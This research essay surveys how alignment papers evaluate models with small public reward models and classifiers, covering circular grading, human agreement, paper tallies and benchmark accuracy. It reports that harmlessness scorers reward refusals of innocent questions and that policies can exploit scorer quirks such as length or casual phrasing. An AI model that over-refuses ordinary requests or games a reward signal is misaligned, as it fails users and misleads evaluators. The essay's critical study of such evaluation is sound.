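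The test doesn't measure whether people would find the reviews more positive, or whether the reviews are any good. A policy that used odd phrases the classifier overrates would have looked like a success on the same graph. The labels were also much cleaner than human ones. They always favoured the review with the higher score, so they were never inconsistent, and a pair scored 0.991 and 0.990 received as firm a label as one scored 0.99 and 0.01. An algorithm that does best under these conditions might not do best when annotators disagree or make mistakes. For summaries and dialogue, where no true reward was available, Rafailov and colleagues graded with GPT-4 and checked a sample of its summary judgements against human ones. Those experiments are better evidence about human preferences than the IMDb graph.

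### Do people agree with sentiment classifiers?

There is a reasonable case for trusting a classifier more on sentiment than on helpfulness. A review's wording usually shows whether it is positive, and the reviewer's star rating provides a label. Helpfulness is harder to judge because it depends on what the user wanted and whether the facts are right. A classifier trained on IMDb reviews can label about 94% of unseen reviews correctly, while the GPT-2 helpful model ranks about 73% of its test pairs correctly. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly, but sentiment is clearly easier to learn from labelled text.

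The human ratings that Li and colleagues collected partly support this case. Crowdworkers rated how well the outputs of seven systems matched the target attribute, using 400 inputs per dataset. The researchers then compared the systems' average ratings with their classifier scores. The rank correlation was 0.991 on Yelp and 0.982 on the romantic and humorous captions, so the classifier put the systems in nearly the same order as people did. On Amazon reviews the correlation was −0.036, which means the two rankings were almost unrelated.

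The seven systems were closer together on Amazon, with average ratings between 2.8 and 3.4 out of 5, than on Yelp, where they ranged from 2.1 to 4.2. The narrow range makes any ranking less stable, but it can't fully explain why the classifier and people disagreed. The system that people rated highest on Amazon had a classifier score of only 48%, while the system with the highest classifier score, 74%, ranked fifth with people. Li and colleagues read the outputs and found the cause. Some kinds of product in the Amazon data had mostly positive reviews and others mostly negative ones, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the product. It became unreliable when a system did what the task required and wrote a negative review of something that customers usually liked.

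Even when a classifier labels sentiment correctly, it measures only part of the task. On Yelp, the system with the highest classifier score, 95.4%, just returned an existing review with the target sentiment. Given a complaint about slow and lazy service, it returned a sentence about a massive veggie hoagie. People judged only 25% of its outputs successful when they also considered grammar and whether the output kept the original content.

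Classifiers also agree with human ratings less on single texts than on averages. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, collected five human ratings for each of 360 sentiment-controlled texts from four generation systems. They tested a BERT classifier with 94.15% accuracy on IMDb, along with their own metric, which has a language model fill in blanks such as "It was ___" after the text. Their metric's correlation with the human sentiment ratings was only 0.29, and the classifier's was lower. On 960 topic-controlled texts, the rank correlation was 0.28 for a topic classifier with 91.54% test accuracy and 0.40 for their metric.

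These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlation on Yelp. A classifier can misjudge many individual texts and still rank systems well, because random errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of outputs. Averaging helps when the classifier only grades finished systems, but best-of-n and data filtering use individual scores, so the errors remain. Averaging also fails when the errors favour one system over another, as they did on Amazon.

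The case for toxicity classifiers is weaker, partly because people agree less about toxicity than about sentiment. Raters in Welbl and colleagues' study reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while those who rated sentiment-controlled text for Ke and colleagues reached 0.63. Some of that gap comes from different procedures. Ke and colleagues discarded any submission in which an annotator rated a deliberately damaged text above the others, which tends to raise agreement.

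## How often published papers depend on these scorers

The papers described so far are examples of a known practice, so they can't show how common it is. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no published count of alignment papers whose main result comes from a small public scorer, or of those that also used that scorer in training.

Published accounts conflict on how researchers use reward models for evaluation. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, says that many studies report a reward model's average score on test prompts. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) says that researchers typically choose two different ranking models, one for training and one for evaluation, "to avoid unfairness". Rewards-in-Context and MAESTRO don't do this for their main results. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 paper gives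 a number to support its statement.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) come closest to answering this question in *Elephant in the Room*. They complain that earlier work used off-the-shelf reward models "arbitrarily without verification" and that few studies report how accurate their reward models are. After testing ten models, some of which barely beat chance, they write that "many alignment studies" rely on such models for evaluation. They suspect that this explains some of the impressive gains in the literature. But they don't give a figure for "many", and their ten models range from 1.4 to 34 billion parameters, which excludes the GPT-2 pair.

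### Counts of neighbouring practices

Gehrmann's citation analysis, which found that reward-model research and metrics research rarely cite each other, may be the closest thing to a statistic on this subject. For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field from Semantic Scholar, a research search engine, and collected about 10,000 citations per field. A cited paper counted as metrics research if its title or abstract contained "metric" or "metrics", and as reward-model research if either contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers, while 15–20% of those in metrics papers went to other metrics papers.

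Matching words is a crude method because many abstracts mention metrics without being about evaluation, which would make the fields look more connected than they are. The analysis also measures only what researchers cite, and a paper that cites no metrics research could still check its results with three held-out scorers. The separation may help explain why circular grading persists, since researchers who seldom read work on evaluation could miss its warnings, but it doesn't show how common such grading is.

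Hartmann and colleagues counted papers, but only for Perspective. They searched three databases, found 768 records, and kept 397 full papers after removing duplicates, irrelevant results and papers they couldn't obtain. Of these, 229 used Perspective in their own research. They found 12 more by following citations from toxicity datasets, for a total of 241. The largest group, 83 papers, tested Perspective as a detector of toxic or hateful text. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, and 18 were critiques. The other 90, or 37%, are the papers on language models mentioned earlier.

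The review also shows how hard this kind of counting is to do well. The first author labelled the papers by hand and used a language model as a cross-check. The two agreed on 97.2% of papers about whether the researchers had used Perspective, but on only 80.3% about what they had used it for. A count of circular grading depends on knowing what researchers used a scorer for, which takes more reading than finding its name in a paper.

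The best published frequencies come from text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text to change its sentiment, formality or another attribute. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, examined 89 papers from leading conferences:

- 77 used an automatic measure of whether the style had changed, usually a classifier.
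- 33 used at least one automatic metric that nobody had validated against human ratings.
- 21 had no human evaluation at all.
- 3 reported statistically significant results for their automatic metrics.

The figure of 33 is probably too low because Ostheimer and colleagues treated a metric as validated for every style transfer task once someone had validated it for one. That assumption can fail badly, as the contrast between Yelp and Amazon reviews in the previous section shows. Human evaluation was also weaker than its use in 68 papers suggests. Only two of those papers found a statistically significant difference between systems, and 67 left out details that another team would need to repeat the study.

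These figures show that a whole field can come to depend on automatic graders with little validation, but they don't transfer directly to alignment. Style transfer researchers often train a new classifier on the dataset they are working with, as Li and colleagues did, while the alignment papers in question use a downloaded one. Ostheimer and colleagues also didn't record whether the grading classifier had helped to train the system. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of text generation papers from 2020 to 2025, recorded, among other things, which metrics each paper used and whether a language model judged the outputs, but neither of these would make clear whether the grader had also been used in training.

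### A tally by topic

A direct count has to start from topics. If the search terms included "GPT-2 reward model" or "Perspective API", nearly every result would use one, and the share would mean nothing. The tally below is separate from the published findings above. It rests on searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026, repeated with start dates of January 2024, 2025 and 2026 except where noted:

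- "multi-objective alignment of language models" gave 13 papers.
- "reward-guided decoding for language model alignment" gave 14, after the exclusion of surveys and a paper on recommender systems.
- "detoxification of language models" and "reducing toxic generation in large language models" (the second with start dates of 2024 and 2025 only) gave 10, after the exclusion of surveys, measurement studies and papers on rewriting existing text.

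A paper counts as dependent if a small public scorer produced its headline result. The tally is incomplete because the headline scorer has been classified for only six of the 37 papers.

| Topic | Papers | Classified | Dependent | 95% interval, if the classified papers were a random draw | Lowest and highest possible count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective alignment | 13 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 21–94% | 2 to 12 of 13 |
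| Reward-guided decoding | 14 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0–56% | 0 to 11 of 14 |
| Detoxification | 10 | 0 | – | – | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| All | 37 | 6 | 2 of 6 | 10–70% | 2 to 33 of 37 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. They are very wide, but they still understate the uncertainty because the six papers are not a random sample. MAESTRO, for instance, was a known example before the search returned it. The last column doesn't assume random sampling, and shows the count if none of the unclassified papers were dependent and the count if all of them were. The share among the 37 could be anywhere from 5% to 89%, so the tally is not enough to tell whether most papers depend on small public scorers or few do.

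Classifying every paper would still leave an imprecise estimate. If 18 of the 37 depended on these scorers, the 95% interval for similar papers would run from about 33% to 64%. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points in either direction would require roughly 100 papers.

### Same scorer, different roles

In both dependent papers, the headline scorer was also the training scorer. One is MAESTRO, for which Lee and colleagues added a check with held-out scorers. The other is by He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, who introduced PAMA, a cheaper way to combine several rewards during reinforcement learning. They ran three experiments, each with one public scorer and one reward for length:

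- GPT-2 wrote film reviews that were supposed to be positive and long, with a small sentiment classifier trained on IMDb reviews as the first reward.
- GPT-2 XL wrote assistant replies that were supposed to be funny and long, with humor-no-humor as the first reward.
- Llama 2 7B wrote replies that were supposed to be harmless and as long as possible, with the GPT-2 harmless model as the first reward.

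The results are curves of those same rewards during training. PAMA's curves mostly rise higher and more steadily than those of two older methods. The main text uses no other evaluator.

This is reasonable evidence about optimisation, as in the IMDb test of DPO. He and Maghsudi also conclude more broadly that PAMA aligns language models with "multiple human values", which the curves can't support. Length is hardly a human value, and the humour classifier gives higher scores to brief, casual replies. A policy that scores well on both humour and length produces long text that the classifier rates as funny, but it is unknown whether people would agree.

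*MetaAligner* (2024), the third classified paper on multi-objective alignment, shows why a tally should record training and grading separately. It describes a model that edits another model's responses to improve them on chosen goals. To build its training data from HH-RLHF, the researchers followed Yang and colleagues in scoring responses with public models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. But for the headline result, they asked GPT-4 whether each edited response was better than the one in the dataset. With Llama 2 Chat 7B as the policy, the 7-billion-parameter editor won 80.8% of these comparisons on average, against 72.7% for a version of Rewards-in-Context.

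That paper doesn't count as dependent, although small public scorers shaped everything the editor learned from HH-RLHF. If any use of such scorers in the experiments were enough, all three classified papers on multi-objective alignment would count.

*MetaAligner* also has a circular result that the tally leaves out. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in its second dataset, UltraFeedback, and then graded the trained editor. The editor averaged 49.8% on that dataset, against 31.5% for the Rewards-in-Context version. Some of that lead could come from the editor learning to match GPT-4's preferences. A count restricted to small scorers would therefore understate how often researchers grade a system with the model that supplied its training signal.

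### What decoding papers do instead

None of the three classified decoding papers relies on a small public scorer for its main result, and each uses a different alternative. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, and a separate reward model trained as an oracle. The oracle learned from the full set of human preference data, while the policy and the model that guided decoding learned from only 10% of it. With more data, the oracle should catch some of the guiding model's mistakes, but it will probably repeat any error that runs through the whole dataset, since both models learned from it.

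*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) presents a way to train reward models. To test one in decoding, the researchers steered a policy using 20 examples for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. GPT-4 then judged whether the steered or the ordinary response was better.

The remaining paper, *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), uses a small model to draft candidate text and a reward model to choose among the drafts. It hardly needs a judge to evaluate the results because it tests the method mostly on mathematics problems and measures the share of correct answers. A flaw in the reward model would lower that share, not inflate it. The paper is a borderline case for the sample because it is more about reasoning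 than preferences. Dropping it would leave two dependent papers out of five.

Some of the unclassified decoding papers have a technical reason to use public models. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), the policy is a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked text and fills in the gaps over several steps. At each step, the method calculates how changing the predicted words would change the reward, then shifts the predictions to increase it. This requires the reward model's internal table of word representations and a backward calculation through the whole network. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, speed up the same kind of guidance by reusing one backward calculation for several words. Both methods need a reward model with open weights, because a commercial service that returns only a score doesn't give them the access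 they require. It also helps if the model is small, because the backward calculation takes a lot of computation.

That explains the choice of training scorer, but researchers could still grade with a different model. Other decoding methods don't need an external reward model. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) derives its reward from the policy's own word probabilities. *SyRuP* (2026) trains a new component to predict whether each possible next word would follow the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

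### Detoxification without a named classifier

The scorer is harder to identify in the detoxification papers because their metrics have standard names that don't specify it. *DESTEIN* (2024) and *UniDetox* (2025) both report the two measures from RealToxicityPrompts. An automatic scorer must have produced these results, but it could be any version of Perspective or a downloaded classifier.

Toxicity scores from different papers can be hard to compare. On non-toxic prompts, unmodified GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 in the original 2020 benchmark, while *DESTEIN* reports 0.296 for unmodified GPT-2 large. The larger model, a different selection of prompts or a retrained scorer could each account for the gap. The new method in *DESTEIN* reduces the figure from 0.296 to 0.012, a large improvement that would look even larger against the 2020 result.

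Circular training seems less likely in detoxification than in multi-objective alignment, because many recent detoxification methods work on the policy's internal activity and don't maximise an external score. *Whispering Experts* (Suau et al., 2024) finds individual neurons that respond differently to toxic and harmless sentences and reduces their activity. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan et al., 2025) identifies a toxic component in the model's parameters and removes it. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko et al., 2024) separates toxic from non-toxic text in the policy's internal representations and steers each new word away from the toxic side. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), the policy flags and rewrites its own toxic output, then trains on the before-and-after pairs.

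These methods can still inherit a classifier's errors. Most of them need examples of toxic text, and if a classifier labelled those examples, the method will learn to suppress whatever that classifier labels as toxic. A full count would therefore have to include papers that used a classifier to label data as well as those that used one as a reward.

At least one of the ten papers includes human ratings. In *CausalDetox* (2026), a method that intervenes on selected parts of the policy lowered human-rated toxicity by 23.3%, compared with 15.4% for an older method of the same kind. This evidence that both methods work does not depend on a classifier.

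*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), a paper outside the sample, includes a stronger check on its grader. One of its goals is to make solutions to mathematics problems more engaging. A Qwen model both labelled the training preferences for this goal and graded the results, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a model from a different company, grade 500 pairs of solutions. GPT-4o rated 96.8% of the aligned model's solutions as engaging, compared with 84.2% of the original model's. The gain was therefore not just a product of Qwen's grading, although both models might rate highly a style that students don't find engaging.

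### Beyond the sample

Even if finished, this tally would cover only three topics, in which dependence on scorers is easy to find. Alignment research also includes work on interpretability, supervising AI systems, deception and security, much of which has no use for a harmlessness score, so a share calculated from the 37 papers shouldn't be applied to the whole field. The papers found also depend on the search engine's ranking and the search phrase, and a different phrase for the same topic would return a somewhat different set.

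Download figures on Hugging Face aren't a good substitute for counting papers. A project can download a model hundreds of times if its servers fetch a fresh copy for each run, or download it once and use it in five papers. Companies and hobbyists download models too, and the counter doesn't record whether anyone used the model for training, for grading or at all.

The tally also doesn't describe the companies that build the leading commercial models. These companies have reported reward-model scores too, but they mostly trained their own scorers. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* includes Anthropic's 2022 paper on HH-RLHF and Meta's paper on Llama 2 among its examples of papers that report such scores. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) notes that Meta balanced two separate reward models when it trained the chat version of Llama 2. Academic researchers who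 start from the base version of Llama 2 often use the much smaller GPT-2 pair instead.

Gehrmann notes that a scorer built around one company's rules is of limited use to anyone else. Academic comparisons mainly need a scorer that anyone can use on any policy, and small public scorers meet that need.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to filter training data, and that the AI company Cohere has used a related process. In those cases an outside scorer affected what large models learned before any reward model was involved. Most of these examples date from 2021 to 2024, so they are poor evidence of how laboratories evaluate the models they release in 2026.

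## How well preference scores match human judgement

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the pairwise accuracy of ten scorers, and a few did worse than chance on part of the test. The scorers are now old, as is GPT-4, the model that helped define the right answers.

### Ten scorers and GPT-4's labels

Liu and colleagues thought HH-RLHF's human labels were too noisy for a fair test, so they showed GPT-4 each pair four times and asked which reply was better. They kept a pair only if GPT-4 gave the same answer at least three times, whether or not that answer matched the human label. They also discarded pairs with empty or identical replies and pairs in which even the preferred reply was toxic.

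GPT-4 often disagreed with people, reversing 29% of the human labels on the training pairs that Liu and colleagues kept, and up to 45% on one of the test sets. The table gives the test results for four of the ten scorers. The three helpful sets differ in which Anthropic models wrote the replies.

| Test set | Pairs kept | Human labels that GPT-4 reversed | GPT-J | Beaver-7B | Pythia-6.9B | Starling-34B |
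|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-base | 1,284 | 485 (38%) | 45.3% | 61.8% | 73.6% | 77.3% |
| Helpful-base | 2,245 | 539 (24%) | 66.1% | 25.4% | 71.4% | 80.5% |
| Helpful-online | 1,063 | 479 (45%) | 58.5% | 65.7% | 64.2% | 74.0% |
| Helpful-rejection | 2,591 | 827 (32%) | 65.2% | 62.1% | 69.1% | 79.4% |
| Mixed | 4,851 | 1,376 (28%) | 66.5% | 46.3% | 72.2% | 80.2% |

What these percentages mean depends on how Liu and colleagues treated the reversed pairs. If they counted GPT-4's choice as correct, "accuracy" means agreement with GPT-4. A scorer that reproduced every human label would then get only 62% on the harmless set (799 of 1,284 pairs) and 55% on helpful-online, which is lower than Beaver-7B's score there.

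The paper never states that the labels were flipped, and its definition of a reversed pair repeats the definition of an unreversed one, apparently by mistake. But it describes both groups as correctly labelled, which only makes sense if GPT-4's answer replaced the human one. A training experiment also suggests that the labels were flipped. DPO policies trained on the cleaned data scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on Starling-34B than those trained on the original data. The cleaning removed less than 5% of the training pairs, so the gain is hard to explain if the remaining labels were unchanged.

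Pythia-6.9B's score of 73.6% on the harmless set is harder to reconcile with flipped labels. The model is probably OpenAssistant's reward model of that size, although the paper links to a plain language model with the same name. OpenAssistant relied heavily on human comparisons, but if the labels were flipped, its model must have matched GPT-4's choice rather than the human label on at least 146 of the 485 reversed pairs. That could happen if many of those human labels were careless mistakes, and flipping is still the more likely explanation.

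### Is GPT-4 a better judge than the crowdworkers?

Some reversals surely corrected errors, but others probably arose because GPT-4 was asked a different question from the crowdworkers. For the harmless labels, crowdworkers chose the less harmful reply, while Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally. If one reply is a refusal and the other is useful but mildly risky, the two instructions can lead to opposite choices without anyone making a mistake. The cleaning also removed 903 of the 2,307 harmlessness test pairs as toxic. In many of those, the crowdworker had presumably picked the less bad of two bad replies, a judgement that a harmlessness scorer needs to get right.

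The prompt also always listed the human-preferred reply first. Language models used as judges often favour one position, and asking four times in the same order can't reveal this. If GPT-4 favoured the first reply, it disagreed with people more than the table suggests, and if it favoured the second, some of the reversals were spurious.

GPT-4's role also gives the Starling models an advantage, because their developers trained them on GPT-4's rankings of responses. Starling-34B may well be the best of the ten, but this test would favour it even if it were not.

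*Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that benchmarks labelled by people were better than versions labelled by GPT-4o at predicting how well a reward model picks responses. The researchers tested 26 open reward models on both kinds of benchmark. They then used each model to pick the best of 32 responses and checked how good the picks were on three tasks, using human ratings for one of them.

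Liu and colleagues compared two scorers directly with human ratings. Three postgraduates rated responses from a policy trained with PPO. The researchers divided each test set into five parts and plotted the average rating for each part against the average scores from GPT-J and Starling-34B. GPT-J's scores followed the ratings poorly, and Starling-34B's followed them reasonably well. However, each part contains different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training only teaches a model to compare responses to the same prompt. A scorer could therefore do poorly on this test and still correctly rank two responses to the same prompt.

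### The results below chance

Beaver-7B scores 25.4% on helpful-base, which is too low to be chance. Random guessing on the 2,245 pairs would give 50%, with a standard error of about one point. A scorer that couldn't interpret its input should also score near 50%. To score 25%, Beaver-7B must be responding to something that affects the judge's choices and ranking it in the opposite direction.

Input format may be part of the explanation. The Beaver models are designed for particular speaker labels, and with the wrong ones, their scores could depend on something crude, such as length. Liu and colleagues don't say which format they used or which Beaver model they tested. The results only partly fit PKU-Alignment's cost model with its sign reversed so that safer replies score higher. That model might do reasonably well on harmless pairs and badly on helpful ones, as Beaver-7B did on the two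 base sets, but this doesn't explain Beaver-7B's 65.7% and 62.1% on the other helpful sets. Its RewardBench results in the same paper, 87.4% on chat and 29.6% on safety, look much more like those of a model trained for helpfulness.

The mixed set has problems too. Liu and colleagues say that it combines the other four, yet five of the ten scorers did better on it than on any of those four, which can't happen if each scorer's result on the mixed set is an average of its results on the others. GPT-4 flagged only 39 of the mixed set's 5,103 original pairs as toxic, so the set can't contain many harmless pairs. Something in the data, the format or the scorer differed between the columns. The 25.4% is best treated as unexplained, so it is weak evidence against the PKU models that Lin and colleagues used as oracles.

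### Four reward models put to work

The paper's most useful evidence comes from its training runs, because people judged the results. Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with PPO four times, using the same settings but a different reward model of about 7 billion parameters each time. People and GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses with the preferred replies in the mixed test set.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on mixed set | RewardBench average | People: win / tie / lose | GPT-4: win / tie / lose |
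|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2% | 51 / 24 / 25 | 56 / 11 / 33 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0% | 58 / 20 / 22 | 62 / 8 / 30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0% | 80 / 12 / 8 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7% | 80 / 18 / 2 | 79 / 5 / 16 |

More accurate reward models produced better policies, and people and GPT-4 agreed on the order. This supports using accuracy as a rough guide, though the evidence comes from four models with one run each. But the gaps in accuracy were not proportional to the gaps in policy quality. Pythia-6.9B was less than two points more accurate than Ziya-7B, yet people preferred its policy's responses 80% of the time, compared with 58% for Ziya-7B's. Starling-7B was another six points more accurate, and its policy lost less often but won no more often. RewardBench wrongly ranked Ziya-7B above Pythia-6.9B.

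The policy trained with Beaver-7B still beat the dataset's replies twice as often as it lost to them. Without a result for Alpaca-7B before PPO, nobody can tell whether that reward model improved the policy, made it worse or had no effect.

The scores during training did not predict the final ranking, because reward models don't share a common scale. Beaver-7B gave its policy the highest average reward of the four and Starling-7B gave the lowest, but the final ranking was the reverse.

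### Newer figures for the same models

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, returned to HH-RLHF's human labels and included several of the scorers discussed here. Their pairwise accuracies were:

- 0.72 for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model
- 0.70 for Starling-7B
- 0.69 for OpenAssistant's Pythia-6.9B
- 0.64 for the GPT-2 helpful model
- 0.62 for the GPT-2 harmless model

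Starling-7B leads Pythia-6.9B by one point with human labels, but by six in Liu and colleagues' mixed set. One would expect this difference if GPT-4's labels favoured a scorer trained on GPT-4's rankings.

These figures may not show how well the scorers work as other researchers download them, because Oprea and Bâra seem to have trained every model further before testing it. E5, a general text model with no earlier preference training, reached 0.67 after this further training, ahead of both GPT-2 models. The test also mixed helpful and harmless pairs, while each GPT-2 model learned only one kind, which may be why both scored below the roughly 73% listed on their model cards for their own test pairs.

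### What 73% accuracy means for comparing systems

Mistakes in the human labels account for some of the errors behind an accuracy of 73%. If 15% of the labels are wrong, independently of the scorer's errors, a measured 73% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%. In *SHARD* (2026), a much larger and newer judge, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons. With a sample of 50, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.

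Random errors also matter much less when the aim is to rank systems. Suppose people would prefer system A's response to system B's on 60% of prompts. A scorer that is right 73% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will prefer A on

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 54.6% of prompts.

Over 2,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so A's lead is clear, though the measured lead is less than half its true size. A large sample also reduces the random error in average scores. If the random error in one response's score has a standard deviation of 1, the error in an average over 2,000 responses has a standard deviation of 1/√2000, or about 0.02.

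The best defence of small scorers is that their average scores can rank policies correctly even when they misjudge individual pairs. Liu and colleagues' results give this some support. Starling-34B's average scores put their four PPO policies in the same order as people did on the mixed set, although it misjudged about one pair in five. Sentiment classifiers showed the same pattern on Yelp reviews. But the four policies were far apart in quality, and the test didn't include the GPT-2 models. Papers often report much smaller gaps, which make policies harder to rank.

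### Errors that averaging can't remove

The argument above assumes that the scorer's errors don't favour either system. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that scorers of this kind have strong and predictable leanings. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a newer family of small language models. Some learned only from the helpful part of the dataset, some only from the harmless part, and some from both. These models are separate from the public GPT-2 scorers but were trained with a very similar recipe.

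Part of the test used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The researchers measured how often each scorer ranked the right response higher, whether that was a refusal or an answer.

| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless part | 98.7% | 5.8% |
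| Helpful part | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both parts | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmless scorers hardly distinguished dangerous questions from innocent ones and scored the refusal higher almost every time. The helpful scorers almost always scored the answer higher. The harmless scorers would therefore look excellent if tested only on the dangerous questions, as would the helpful scorers if tested only on the innocent ones. These results make the yogurt refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiments much less surprising.

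A bias toward refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose systems A and B are equally good on 85% of prompts, and on the other 15% A refuses an innocent question that B answers well. People would prefer A on 42.5% of all prompts. A scorer that scores the refusal higher in 94% of those cases would rate A above B on 56.6%. With 2,000 prompts, this wrong result would look highly significant, and increasing the sample to 20,000 would make it look more certain without correcting it.

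The helpfulness scorers picked the better reply only 21–23% of the time on three sets of adversarial pairs, in which the worse reply looks better. A method could therefore score well with them by making responses sound more helpful without following the instruction more closely.

Length is another possible source of bias, but HH-RLHF's labels favour longer responses only slightly. Oprea and Bâra found that the preferred texts were only 16 characters longer on average, out of more than 900. A scorer can still exaggerate such a weak tendency, particularly when a trained policy writes responses much longer than any in the scorer's training data.

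Changing the scorer helps only if the new one has different biases, and many public reward models share training data. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, developers had trained more than 501 of them on HH-RLHF alone by October 2026. People can share a scorer's biases too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that researchers use human approval both to train a reward model and to check the resulting policy, so failures in the two are correlated. A confident but false answer can fool annotators at both stages.

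### Where small scorers stand on the benchmarks

Since 2024, researchers have had standard tests for reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four sections covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Its creators looked for pairs with a subtle but checkable difference, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact, which avoids some of the vagueness of HH-RLHF's labels. The paper also reports how readily different reward models favour refusals.

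Liu and colleagues report averages for four 7-billion-parameter scorers, ranging from 59.2% for Beaver-7B to 74.7% for Starling-7B. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers a wider pool of public models, with scores from 47.8 to 95.0, so those four are weak to middling by current standards. As that paper's title suggests, a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee less social bias.

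*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people and is harder. Scores average about 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*, partly because of the format. In most tasks, the scorer must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.

The model cards for the GPT-2 pair give accuracy only on HH-RLHF. The closest benchmark results are Tanwar and Atanasova's for their own small scorers. On RewardBench 2's factuality tasks, the scorers trained on helpful data picked the right response 28% of the time, and those trained on harmless data 33%. On tasks that required following precise instructions, the figures were 23% and 26%. These scorers are evidently very poor at judging whether an answer is true or does exactly what the user asked, although most readers would expect an axis labelled "helpfulness" to measure both.

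### Does higher accuracy lead to better policies?

Benchmark accuracy matters most if it predicts what happens when researchers use the scorer. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, in a setting where they could define the right answer. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true judge of quality and the other nine as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 pairings.

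For each pairing, they measured the imperfect scorer's accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and used it to optimise a policy. They compared the gain in true quality with the gain from optimising for the true judge directly:

(quality after using the imperfect scorer − starting quality) / (quality after using the true judge − starting quality).

A ratio of 1 means the scorer's errors don't make the resulting policy any worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO. More accurate scorers usually produced better policies, but scorers with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones.

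Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply if a score is simply true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. The integral in their paper reduces to

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(s / e),

where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the noise. At 73% accuracy, the noise is about 1.13 times as large as the real variation in quality. The expected share of any gain in score that reflects better quality is s² / (s² + e²), or 44%. In the experiments, some pairings departed clearly from this prediction, so random noise wasn't the only problem.

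The artificial setting probably made accuracy look like a better guide to usefulness than it is for public scorers. All ten models had the same architecture and mostly the same data, and differed only in how many labels were wrong. Public scorers also differ in size and training data, including the kinds of text it contains, so there are more ways for equally accurate scorers to differ in usefulness.

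Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs contrasted top-ranked responses with middling ones, and best-of-n results best when they contrasted middling responses with poor ones. The GPT-2 scorers' old test pairs are therefore even less informative about a policy that writes better responses than Anthropic's 2022 models did.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness doesn't depend on human taste. They used a policy to generate up to 1,024 solutions per problem and measured how far each reward model's score drifted from the actual share of correct answers as the reward model chose from more solutions. They then built 16 versions of a benchmark to see which predicted this drift.

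The version modelled on RewardBench had almost no predictive power, with an r² of 0.03 (1 would be perfect prediction). Its correct solutions came from people and averaged 219 tokens, while its wrong ones came from an early GPT-4 model that tended to write longer solutions, so a reward model could often pick the right solution by preferring the shorter one. The best version, with an r² of 0.94, compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models and counted a success only when every correct one scored higher than every incorrect one.

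Even that benchmark wasn't the best guide to PPO results, because the resulting policy also depends on the training method and its settings. When Kim and colleagues extended the work to safety with nine reward models, scores on another benchmark, RM-Bench, correlated negatively with the quality of the chosen responses. Their own design had a rank correlation above 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini judged the safety results, and its judgements were unstable.

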